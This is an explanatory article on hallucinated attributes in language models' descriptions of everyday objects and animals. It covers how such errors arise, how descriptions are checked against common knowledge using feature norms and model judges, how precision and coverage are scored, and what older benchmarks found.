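# Hallucinated attributes in language models' descriptions of everyday objects and animals, and prompts that reduce them

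## What is a hallucinated attribute?

A hallucinated attribute is a property that a language model's description gives to a kind of thing that lacks it, such as fur on a penguin. Researchers use "hallucination" more generally for false statements in a model's output. Most readers could not check many of the notorious cases from memory, such as the non-existent court cases and made-up medical references listed in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025). But models also sometimes make mistakes about things that nearly every adult could describe unaided, such as eggs, penguins and typewriters.

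People use such descriptions for different purposes. Psychologists who build feature norms (tables of the attributes that people list for, or accept as true of, a set of concepts) can have a model fill in rows that would otherwise take many hours of volunteers' time. Some image classifiers match photographs against a written description of each category, so a wrong attribute makes the classifier check for something that no photograph will show. Ordinary readers also ask models for descriptions, and a small child, unlike an adult, may well believe one that says penguins are furry.

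### How a model writes a description

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The user supplies a prompt, such as "Describe a penguin". A neural network uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one token and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the model produces a special end-of-response token. Unless the model has a search tool, the program doesn't look anything up. "Webbed feet" appears in the description because those words were a probable continuation of the words before them.

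The same request can bring different answers because in practice programs sample, which means picking each token at random, weighted by the probabilities. Always taking the most probable token would yield identical text from an identical context, but that text tends to be generic and repetitive. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin use the example "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, so even the most probable word is chosen less than half the time. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. The program divides each word's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

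Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "A penguin has a thick coat of" a model assigns a probability of 0.96 to "feathers" and 0.03 to "fur". About three in a hundred descriptions that reach this point will say the penguin has fur. Since each token becomes part of the context for later tokens, those descriptions may go on to explain how soft and dense the fur is. Each description is only one sample, so a false attribute in it might also appear in nearly every other sample or in almost none.

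### Attributes, claims and generics

An attribute is a property that a description gives to a kind of thing, such as a part, colour, number, material, ability or use. To judge a description, a checker first splits it into atomic claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own. "Two webbed feet" could count as one claim or as two (two feet, and webbing on them). In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) leave that choice to whoever designs the evaluation, and want the designer to make the unit explicit.

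Almost every claim in a description of a kind is a generic, a general statement that allows exceptions. The philosopher Leslie, in *Generics*, describes generics as general claims about kinds made without words such as "all" or "most". They also don't specify how many members have the property. The encyclopedia article *Generic Generalizations* illustrates this with the question "how many ravens are black?", which can be answered with "most ravens are black" but not with "ravens are black". Generics vary greatly in how many exceptions they allow. "Dogs are mammals" seems to allow none, "ravens are black" is true despite a few albino ravens, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them.

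Generics also don't always hold for a kind's subtypes. In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) give the example that birds can fly and penguins are birds, but penguins can't fly. They were concerned that databases of everyday knowledge store generics but rarely their exceptions, so a program that reasons from these databases will draw wrong conclusions.

An attribute is false if the kind of thing lacks it even allowing for the usual exceptions, as with hooves on a lion. One counterexample is not enough to make an attribute false. "Ducks lay eggs" is not a hallucination, although male ducks don't lay them, and neither is a lion's mane, although lionesses usually lack one. Some claims are harder to classify because they hold for a good part of the kind and fail for the rest, and reasonable judges will disagree about them.

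Self-contradiction is a separate fault, in which a model makes two statements about the same thing that cannot both be true, whether in one description or in two different answers. Common knowledge means what nearly all ordinary adults judge true of a thing when asked.

### A penguin, claim by claim

The following description is invented. No model produced it, and it packs more trouble into five sentences than a real one usually would.

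> The penguin is a flightless bird with webbed feet. Short, dense fur covers its body. It lives on the Antarctic ice and eats fish. A gland above each eye removes surplus salt from its blood. When a leopard seal comes near, the penguin flies up to a higher ledge.

It splits into eight atomic claims, if one ignores the leopard seal.

| Claim | Is it true of penguins? | Would nearly all adults accept it? |
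|---|---|---|
| A penguin is a bird | True | Yes |
| It cannot fly | True, but contradicts the claim about the ledge | Yes |
| It has webbed feet | True | Yes |
| Fur covers its body | False: penguins have feathers | No |
| It lives on the Antarctic ice | True only of some species | Probably |
| It eats fish | True | Yes |
| A gland above each eye removes salt | True | No, because few have heard of it |
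| It flies up to a ledge | False, and contradicts "cannot fly" | No |

A reader who had never heard of penguins could still see that the claim about flying contradicts another claim in the description, but couldn't tell which of the two is false. The fur is harder to identify as an error because nothing else in the description conflicts with it, so the reader would need outside knowledge.

Tone doesn't help identify a hallucinated attribute either. "Short, dense fur covers its body" sounds as confident as "eats fish". If anything, the gland, which is real, sounds more like an invention. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out that current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output sounds plausible and plausible wording doesn't distinguish accurate outputs from hallucinated ones. An error in a confident sentence gives the reader no cue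 to check it. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in applications of language models, notes that a model may hedge a well-supported claim and assert an unsupported one. Even emphatic wording is weak evidence of accuracy, since Jurafsky and Martin note that models will write "definitely" when they are wrong.

The last two columns of the table differ on two claims, the ice and the gland. Many adults picture all penguins on Antarctic ice, though the Galápagos penguin lives at the equator. Hardly anyone could confirm that penguins have the gland. A strict zoologist would accept five of the eight claims: bird, flightless, webbed feet, fish and gland. A panel of ordinary adults would probably also accept five, but with the ice in place of the gland. Precision, the share of stated claims that are true, is five eighths for both, although they disagree about a quarter of the claims.

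"False" and "not common knowledge" are therefore different verdicts, and a checker who merges them will punish a model for knowing more than the panel. The definition that Liu and colleagues propose is useful here because it forces the choice into the open. An evaluator has to name a reference world $W$, which is whatever counts as the source of truth, and a conflict policy $P$, which settles which source wins when two disagree. A truth function $T$ then marks each atomic claim as true, false or unknown. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ that contains the claims $C(y)$, the output hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

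$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

The claim about the salt gland is true if the reference is zoology. If the reference is common knowledge, the claim is unknown, and an unknown claim is not a hallucination. The zoologist and the panel give different answers about the Antarctic ice, so the conflict policy has to determine which answer prevails. The definition classifies a description as a hallucination whether one of its eight claims is false or all eight are, so anyone testing whether a prompt helps must also count the false claims.

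Common knowledge is the natural reference for errors about everyday things, because the complaint is that the model misstates what everybody knows. But it can miss errors about facts that most people don't know. If the invented description had put the penguin's salt gland in its feet, few adults could have objected, and the error would have counted as unknown rather than false.

### Where these errors sit among hallucinations

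The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant, according to Liu and colleagues, a translation unrelated to the source text. Later work extended it to false statements about the world. Surveys now commonly separate the two senses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the prompt or accompanying material. When a model writes a description from memory, there is no source document to contradict, so any false attributes are factuality errors.

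Papers classify self-contradiction differently. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes eleven types of hallucination and puts contradiction within an output under faithfulness, because it can be detected without external facts. Its example is a recipe that begins as a White Grapefruit Mule and ends as a Red one. Cossio gives logical inconsistency its own category, which also includes contradictions between separate answers, and *LAAF* likewise lists it apart from factual contradiction. All three treat conflict with the world and conflict within the text as different faults. In *HAD*'s scheme, the penguin's fur is a "factual recall error", a single wrong atomic fact. The two claims about flight form a contradiction within the output, and the one about the ledge is also factually wrong. An imaginary organ would count as a "fabricated entity". The salt gland is real, but it looks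 like a fabricated entity to anyone who has not heard of it.

The two faults also differ in how easily a program can find them. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to detect and label hallucinations, then measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of real errors it found. It scored 74 on contradictions within an output but only 36 on factual recall errors, many of which it labelled as no hallucination. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the detector's limited background knowledge. GPT-4o had planted most of the test errors, so the exact scores may not carry over to natural mistakes. The gap is unsurprising, since a detector can find a contradiction by reading the output alone but needs outside knowledge to recognize a wrong fact.

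Kim and colleagues define hallucination differently, and their categories bear directly on whether better prompts can help. They reserve the term for confident errors and count uncertain answers, such as "I am not sure, but maybe fur", separately. *LAAF* rejects confidence as the defining property, but the disagreement hardly matters for a description like the penguin's, which contains no hedges. Kim and colleagues then divide the confident errors by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but no hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, meaning that the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. If none does, they call it a confabulation. About ten rewordings gave fairly stable labels. When they re-examined 14 existing methods on two models, those for reducing errors worked far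 better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

For the penguin, one would ask the model in ten different ways what covers a penguin's body and check whether any answer mentions feathers. At least one very likely would, since texts that mention penguins' feathers are fairly common. Most false attributes of familiar things are probably semantic illusions, which prompting is more likely to correct. The error about flight needs hardly any test, because the same description already states the right answer. The label depends on how many rewordings are tried, since an eleventh may produce the right answer and show that an apparent confabulation is a semantic illusion. Later wrong answers would not change the label back.

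Captions that misstate a picture are a different problem, though the vocabulary overlaps. For models that take images as well as text, Cossio lists "attribute" errors alongside errors about which objects are present and how they relate. An attribute error there means a wrong colour, shape or material for an object in one particular image, so the caption is checked against the picture. King penguin chicks are brown, so a caption that calls one black and white is wrong about the photograph, even though penguins in general are black and white. "The penguin is flying" is an accurate caption for a cartoon of a penguin in mid-air, although real penguins can't fly.

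## How is a description checked against common knowledge?

Checking a description takes four steps: splitting the text into atomic claims, choosing a standard to compare them with, labeling each claim, and turning the labels into a score. Most current methods follow *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which developed the procedure on model-written biographies. Annotators split each biography into atomic claims rather than sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Other annotators compared the claims with English Wikipedia and marked each as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost about four dollars to check, so researchers soon used language models for both splitting and labeling. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes an open-source version of the automated procedure.

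Even splitting a description into claims involves judgment. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that earlier methods treat every claim as plausibly verifiable. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, so it should keep "penguins have webbed feet" and drop "penguins are delightful to watch". The extraction is also unstable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues found that two runs of VeriScore on the same answers gave identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two of those researchers labelled 300 extracted claims by hand and agreed that 24 were not claims.

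FActScore assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but descriptions checked against common knowledge don't, because no encyclopedia records what nearly every adult would accept about a penguin. Researchers have instead used lists of attributes that people wrote, yes-or-no judgments, databases of everyday facts, and other language models.

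### Lists of attributes

Psychologists build feature norms by asking volunteers to list the properties of a concept such as "turtle". The best-known set, the McRae norms, covers 541 concepts. Thirty people described each one, and the compilers kept a property if at least five of them listed it. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) covers 638 concepts, also with 30 people each, but includes every property that at least two people listed, so that users can choose their own cut-off.

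The working tally for the turtle shows a problem with using such lists as a standard of truth: people leave out attributes that are obviously true. Twenty-three people wrote that a turtle has a shell and 18 that it swims, but only five mentioned four legs, four a tail and two a head. A fifth person wrote "has a little tail", so the tail would meet the McRae cut-off of five only if the compilers merged the two phrasings. The head would still fall short.

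An attribute is missing from a norm when too few people thought to mention it, which doesn't mean that people reject it. Yet researchers have often treated unlisted attributes as false. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) point out in *COMPS* that volunteers listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals in the CSLB norms. A test that treated the other 146 as unable to breathe would have marked a model wrong for saying that they can. The *COMPS* test used a version of the norms that researchers had extended by hand, covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

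The lists also vary between studies. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* compares the number of attributes per concept in a new set with the number in the two older ones. The correlation is only 0.28 with the McRae norms and 0.29 with CSLB, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some knowledge may be missing from every list because people find parts of what they know hard to put into words, as *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* notes.

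Norms that record which attributes people list for a concept work better for comparing two attributes than for declaring one of them false. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses the McRae norms to compare opposed attributes, such as warm and cool. For each concept, it divides the number of people who listed one attribute by the number who listed either. Most results are close to 0 or 1. But the formula includes a small constant to avoid division by zero, and as printed it gives 1 when nobody listed either attribute, so the result is informative only for concepts where somebody listed at least one of the two.

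### Asking people yes or no: the NOVA study

In feature verification, researchers ask people directly whether each attribute is true of each concept, which catches true attributes that people leave out when they list features themselves. Few people list "has a long neck" for anything but giraffes and swans. When asked, though, most agree that it is true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello, according to *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025). The drawback is that every pairing of a concept with an attribute needs its own question. The Leuven norms, a Dutch-language set from Belgium, include full tables of such judgments, but only within particular domains such as animals and artifacts.

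Suresh and colleagues wanted a table that covered every pair of a concept and an attribute, so they tested whether language models could fill it in. The result, NOVA, has 786 concrete concepts, from broad categories such as "animal" and "vehicle" down to "robin" and "trout". Fifty people listed attributes for them. The researchers merged near-identical phrasings, which left about 20,000 attributes, and drew about 8,200 of these at random. Pairing each concept with each sampled attribute gave roughly 6.4 million pairs, far too many for volunteers to check.

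Suresh and colleagues therefore collected human answers for a sample of 10,545 pairs. The 556 participants saw one pair at a time, such as "alligator" and "has legs", and pressed a key for true or false. Each pair received at least five judgments. Participants were instructed to mark a property as true if it was sometimes true (dogs are brown), and to judge subjective properties by common consensus (dogs are cute). They still disagreed on about 40% of the pairs. The researchers used the 6,122 unanimous pairs as the truth and excluded the rest, because either answer from a model would have matched at least one person.

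The 40% probably overstates real disagreement. If each participant pressed the wrong key 5% of the time, groups of five would split on 23% of pairs even when they all agreed. But leaving out the disputed pairs also makes the test easier. Real descriptions will contain some claims of the kind that divided the participants, and a checker's score on the unanimous pairs doesn't measure how well it handles them.

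The models received a short question asking whether property *x* was true for concept *y*, to be answered in one word. In the zero-shot version the question stood alone. In the two-shot version, two solved examples came first, one true and one false. Suresh and colleagues tried several open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They scored each with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well a judge separates two kinds of case:

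$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of true pairs that the model labels true, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of false pairs that it labels true. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and higher proportions become positive. A model that labels true and false pairs "true" equally often has a d′ of 0. For 95% hits and 5% false alarms, $z(0.95) = 1.645$ and $z(0.05) = -1.645$, so d′ is about 3.3.

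GPT-4o with two examples beat every open model. The best open model, Google's Flan-T5 XXL with two examples, beat GPT-4o without examples. Flan-T5 XXL answered "true" too readily, which gave it many hits but also many false alarms. The researchers then sent each open model's "true" answers to GPT-4o and kept only those that GPT-4o also accepted. This improved every model, and the pairs of models did better than GPT-4o alone. A second check like this can only turn "true" into "false", so it can't add hits, but it helps when it removes many false alarms and few hits.

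Suresh and colleagues used Flan-T5 with the GPT-4o re-check to complete the table. Flan-T5 answered "true" for 534,010 pairs, about 8% of the total. The finished table has about 700 attributes per concept, against about 20 in the version built from people's lists alone. Flan-T5's "true" answers already average 679 for each of the 786 concepts, so GPT-4o seems to have removed rather few of them, if both figures are right.

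To test whether the extra attributes were informative, Suresh and colleagues asked 31 students which of two things was more similar to a third. They chose 1,424 questions on which the two tables gave opposite answers, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. The students' majority answer matched the enlarged table's on 86% of the questions. This is good evidence that the added attributes are informative as a group, but weak evidence about any single entry, and the researchers accept that some of the additions may be false positives.

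### How a good checker produces many wrong verdicts

A checker with a high d′ can still be wrong in many of its "true" verdicts when few of the pairs are true. If a checker with 95% hits and 5% false alarms judges 1,000 pairs, of which only 100 are true, it labels 140 pairs "true", and 45 of those are false.

| | Checker answers "true" | Checker answers "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair is true | 95 | 5 | 100 |
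| Pair is false | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The checker answers "true" for 140 pairs and is right about 95 of them, or 68%. Nearly a third of the attributes it adds to the table are false, even though it makes a mistake on only one pair in twenty, because false pairs outnumber true ones nine to one. That ratio is realistic for feature verification, since most attributes are false of most things, and Flan-T5's 8% suggests a similar ratio for NOVA.

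The winning combination in NOVA had a d′ above 3.0, but very different checkers can have the same d′. A checker with a d′ of exactly 3 could have 95% hits and 8.8% false alarms, or 75% hits and 1% false alarms. On the same 1,000 pairs, the first checker would be right 55% of the time when it labeled an attribute "true", and the second 89% of the time. The second is better for making a table with few false attributes, although it misses a quarter of the true ones. Reports should give the hit and false-alarm rates as well as d′.

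In descriptions the proportions are reversed, because most of what a model writes about a familiar thing is true. Suppose 100 of 2,000 claims are false, and the checker catches 95% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. It then rejects 95 of the false claims and 95 of the 1,900 true ones. Half of the claims it rejects are true, and counting its rejections would give a false-attribute rate of 9.5% when the real rate is 5%. Models stronger than GPT-4o will make fewer errors as checkers, but the models that write the descriptions are improving too, and a checker has to be more accurate when fewer claims are false.

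### How far people agree

Some claims are neither true nor false by common knowledge. For *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, for facts with openings such as "A weird fact:" and collected 20,000 statements in a dataset called CommonClaim. Two people labelled each statement true, false or neither, according to what a typical person would know. "Neither" covered opinions, vague statements and obscure facts.

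Casper and colleagues counted a statement as true if both people chose "true", or if one chose "true" and the other "neither". They applied the same rule to false statements. They classed 60% of the statements as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. One false statement was that the child of identical twins is also a twin. "Rainforests are amazing places" and a statement about the legal definition of "crayfish" were both classed as neither. A statement about the penguin's salt gland would probably get the same label as the opinion about rainforests.

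The 22% can't be used to estimate how often models misdescribe ordinary things, because the prompts asked for strange and counterintuitive facts. The figures on agreement are more useful here. The two labels matched for 60.5% of statements. In another 27.7%, one person chose "true" or "false" and the other chose "neither", and in 11.7% one chose "true" and the other "false". With only two labels per statement, nobody can tell a careless answer from a real difference of opinion.

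*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) uses ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, with about 23 people rating each statement. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. Only 12 out of 21 agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up". For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and everyone asked expected most others to agree. Nguyen and colleagues also cite audits of commonsense tests in which relabelling overturned up to a quarter of the official answers.

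They conclude that common sense has no single answer key, and they score people and models by how often they agree with the majority and how often they correctly predict the majority's view. On this measure, 25 of the 35 models fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of the participants. Most of these models are now old, and the ranking matters less here than the objection to using a single answer key.

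The objection is weaker for attributes of everyday things than for common sense in general. Many of the statements that divided people were sayings, and Nguyen and colleagues note that people agree much more often about simple, literal statements. "Penguins have feathers" is a statement of this kind. A sensible standard for descriptions would use many judges, count a claim as false only when nearly all of them reject it, and report contested claims separately. The number of claims in each group is also useful to know, since a prompt might turn false claims into merely debatable ones.

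### Databases and model judges

Asking 20 people about every claim in every description is expensive, so researchers look for ways to check claims automatically. Databases such as ConceptNet store everyday facts that a program can look up. They share the main weakness of listed norms, which is that a missing entry doesn't make a claim false. In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) doubt that existing databases contain all the knowledge required for everyday inference.

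FActScore and VeriScore instead search ordinary text for support, but Jayaweera and colleagues argue that this approach suits commonsense statements badly. Few people write down what everyone already knows, so a search may find no passage that supports an obvious claim. Most such methods then count the claim as unsupported, as if it were false. The size of this effect depends on which text is searched. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the same claims from biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote long answers.

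A partial remedy is to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't support. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) did this in *Beyond Precision* for six models on three sets of prompts. Unsupported claims were the largest group for every model and every set, and contradicted claims were much rarer. For everyday objects and animals, contradiction is the better sign of a false attribute. A text saying that penguins have feathers contradicts the claim that they have fur, but the lack of a text saying that penguins have two eyes is no reason to doubt that they do.

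The other option is to ask a model to judge the description from memory, without a reference text, as in the NOVA study. The judge can even be the model that wrote the description, since models sometimes reject their own answers. This method worked badly on Min and colleagues' biographies. Human annotators found that 42.5% of one early model's claims were supported, but ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% without any text and 47.6% with passages from Wikipedia. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. Those biographies included obscure people, about whom a 2023 model knew little. NOVA's results suggest that memory is much more reliable for familiar animals and objects, such as alligators and accordions.

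More recent checkers can instead reject claims they should accept. Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore with their own labels on the claims where both annotators agreed. Its verdicts matched the labels for 97% of the claims it accepted, but only 65% of those it rejected. People should therefore recheck a sample of a model judge's rejections as well as its acceptances. Agreement between several model judges can't replace this check, because they can agree with each other far more than with people, as *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found with legal texts.

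A judge model's ratings can also measure something other than truth. Jayaweera and colleagues had two models write commonsense statements to help with a reasoning task. To measure factuality, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how helpful each statement was for reaching the right answer, on a scale of 1 to 10, and counted only a 9 or 10 as correct. By this measure, about 64% of the statements from gpt-oss-120b were correct on the easier of two datasets, against 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. A true but unhelpful statement would have counted as wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models' statements were false.

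Arguments can also sway judges. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and 17 models rated the plausibility of answers to everyday questions. Model-written arguments for an answer raised both groups' average ratings, and arguments against it lowered them. If a description wrongly gives a penguin fur, an explanation of how the fur keeps out the cold is such an argument. It seems safer to show the judge each claim separately, provided that every "it" has been replaced with the name of the object or animal.

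### Precision and coverage

Once every claim has a label, the simplest score is precision. A model's FActScore is the average precision of its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. Min and colleagues noted that a model may score higher by writing less or refusing more often, without being more useful. They recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

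Amatya and colleagues tested training methods meant to make models more factual. The method with the highest precision produced extremely short answers, averaging 0.6 claims per biography, of which 0.4 were supported. On another set of prompts, its answers averaged 0.1 claims each, and its precision was 10% if answers with no claims counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

Coverage is the share of the true attributes that a description includes. It is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of what is true of a penguin. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, Wei and colleagues got around this in 2024, in the work that introduced the LongFact prompts and the SAFE checker. They chose a number $K$, the number of supported claims that a reader might want, and gave no further credit beyond it. If an answer makes $T$ claims, of which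 $S$ are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R_K$ stands in for coverage. Their combination, F1@K, is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The invented penguin description had five true claims out of eight by either standard. With $K = 8$ both parts are 0.625, and so is F1@K. With $K = 5$ the description has said enough, $R_K$ is 1, and the score rises to 0.77.

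*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this method, with GPT-5 as VeriScore's checker and $K$ set to the median number of supported claims in the answers of all the models compared. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead.

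Jafari and colleagues replaced $K$ with a list of facts. They retrieved documents on each topic, had a model extract the facts, and measured coverage, the share of these facts that an answer contained. A weighted version gives more credit for facts that are relevant and central to the topic. The model with the longest answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had the highest coverage on the LongFact prompts (44%) and the lowest precision (29%). But GPT-4o mini had nearly the same coverage (43%) and the highest precision (39%) with far fewer claims.

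For everyday things, feature norms could provide the list of attributes to check against. The number of people who mention an attribute is a fair measure of how much it matters, but a poor test of whether it is true. For example, 23 people mentioned a turtle's shell, so a description that omits it misses more than one that omits the head. Listed norms would then measure coverage, and yes-or-no judgments would measure precision.

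VeriScore gives credit for supported claims even when they are repeated or irrelevant. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out the irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers. A model could raise its score for describing a penguin by adding that it has a head, two eyes and a body. Comparing prompts fairly therefore requires checking for padding as well as brevity.

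### Comparing two prompts

Suppose someone tests two prompts on the same 100 concepts. Prompt A asks for a full description, and prompt B asks for a brief and careful one. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per description | 12 | 6 |
| Share of claims that are false | 5% | 4% |
| False claims per description | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| True claims per description | 11.40 | 5.76 |
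| F1@K of an average description, K = 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| F1@K of an average description, K = 10 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Prompt B cuts the false claims per description by 0.36, or 60%, mostly by making the descriptions shorter. If prompt A's descriptions were cut to six claims each with the same 5% error rate, they would contain 0.30 false claims, so length accounts for 0.30 of the reduction and accuracy for 0.06. If the error rate is changed first and the length second, length accounts for 0.24 and accuracy for 0.12. The shorter descriptions also contain about half as many true claims. B therefore scores higher on F1@K if the reader wants five facts, but not if the reader wants ten.

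Even the small gain in accuracy might come from a difference in length. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% when a model wrote biographies of about 500 words instead of 100. For descriptions of facts, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%, a drop about as large as the difference between the two invented prompts. A better experiment would ask for the same number of claims under both prompts and compare precision.

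The last step is to check whether a difference of one percentage point could be due to chance. Prompt A produced 1,200 claims, 5% of them false. If each claim were an independent trial, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.2 points. But claims in the same description are not independent. Min and colleagues found that precision was worse in the later parts of biographies, which they attributed partly to earlier errors carrying over. The 60 false claims could be spread over 60 concepts, or they could be all 12 claims about each of five concepts. In the second case, the experimenter has effectively observed five failures in 100 concepts, and the margin of error is about 4.3 points. Counting claims would then make the result look more than three times as precise as it is.

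The uncertainty should therefore be computed over concepts. One simple method is the bootstrap, which Amatya and colleagues applied to whole prompts. The experimenter draws 100 concepts at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and includes every claim that either prompt produced about each one. They compute the difference between the prompts, repeat the draw 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Keeping the two descriptions of a concept together also removes some noise, since a concept that is hard to describe under one prompt is probably hard under the other. The range shows how much the difference might change with another 100 concepts of the same sort. Collecting more claims about the original 100 would do little to narrow it.

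## How often do models get ordinary things wrong?

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for how often a model from 2025 or 2026 gets things wrong in free-form descriptions of everyday things. The available figures come from related tasks, such as filling in a missing number, finishing a sentence about board games, listing the features of a woodpecker or answering elementary questions. The share of wrong answers falls from more than half in 2020 to about 2% for the best model in November 2026, partly because models improved and partly because the tests differ.

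### Four legs for a bird

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether language models could supply simple numerical facts. Most were masked-word models such as Google's BERT, which fill a gap in a sentence using the words on either side. When the researchers hid the number in "A bird usually has two legs", the larger version of BERT gave "four" a higher probability than "two".

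The test, NumerSense, uses sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday statements. Lin and colleagues picked out sentences containing one of twelve number words, corrected them by hand, and kept the 1,131 that every annotator accepted. About a third concern objects ("a bicycle has two tires") and another 13.5% concern biology ("ants have six legs"). The model ranks the twelve number words and is correct if it ranks the right one first. Blind guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

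The researchers then added adjectives to the sentences. Inserting "round" in a sentence about wheels, for example, changed BERT's answer from "four" to "two". The full set has 3,145 sentences, including the originals.

| | Original sentences | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.9% | 24.7% |
| BERT-Large | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, after training on similar sentences | 54.1% | 47.5% |
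| People, from memory | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| People, with Wikipedia | 96.3% | 93.7% |

The second column understates the effect of the adjectives because it includes the original sentences. On the added sentences alone, BERT-Large's accuracy works out at about 21%. The human scores are based on the majority answers of groups of three people on a sample of 300 sentences. These groups got about one in ten wrong without looking anything up.

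Some of the models' correct answers were probably luck. Lin and colleagues replaced "bird" with 1,000 random words in a prompt about how many legs a bird has. On average, BERT-Large gave "four" a probability of 39% and "two" 18%. A model that favors "four" regardless of the noun would give the right number for dogs, but not for birds, without using any information about the animal.

These old scores are still a useful record of how badly a model could do on facts a child knows, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate of any model people use today.

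### Statements written by GPT-3

For *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate roughly 6.5 million commonsense statements about events, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". Three people rated each statement in a sample of 3,000. They accepted 78.5%, rejected 18.7% and gave no judgement on the rest.

The 18.7% includes statements that were incoherent or merely odd, as well as false ones. In one incoherentrejected statement, a person can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. In an odd one, someone has a fire in the bath. Raters also rejected 11.3% of comparable statements written by people, so GPT-3 did about seven percentage points worse. When West and colleagues had GPT-3 complete events written by people instead of events it had generated itself, the rejection rate rose to 24.1%, which they thought was probably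 due to the change in events and differences between raters.

In *I2D2*, Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) came closer to descriptions of things by asking GPT-3 for generic statements about concepts such as bicycles and board games. Some of the concepts, however, were goals, such as getting better at chess. Each prompt contained an instruction, six examples and the opening of a sentence, such as "A bicycle has". The researchers sampled four statements for each of 300 concepts, and three people marked each one true, false, "don't know" or garbled.

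Raters judged valid 53.3% of the statements from the original GPT-3 (davinci), 60.6% from a smaller version trained to follow instructions (curie-instruct), and 81.9% from the large version with such training (davinci-instruct). Depending on the version, 18% to 47% of statements were not valid. Training mattered more than size between the first two versions.

One reason to think these rates are too high for ordinary descriptions is that the raters were strict, or at least reluctant to accept sentences shown out of context. In a separate comparison, they accepted only 76% of the sentences in GenericsKB, a collection extracted mostly from human-written text that includes entries such as "Friendship is the hidden energy calling nations to justice."

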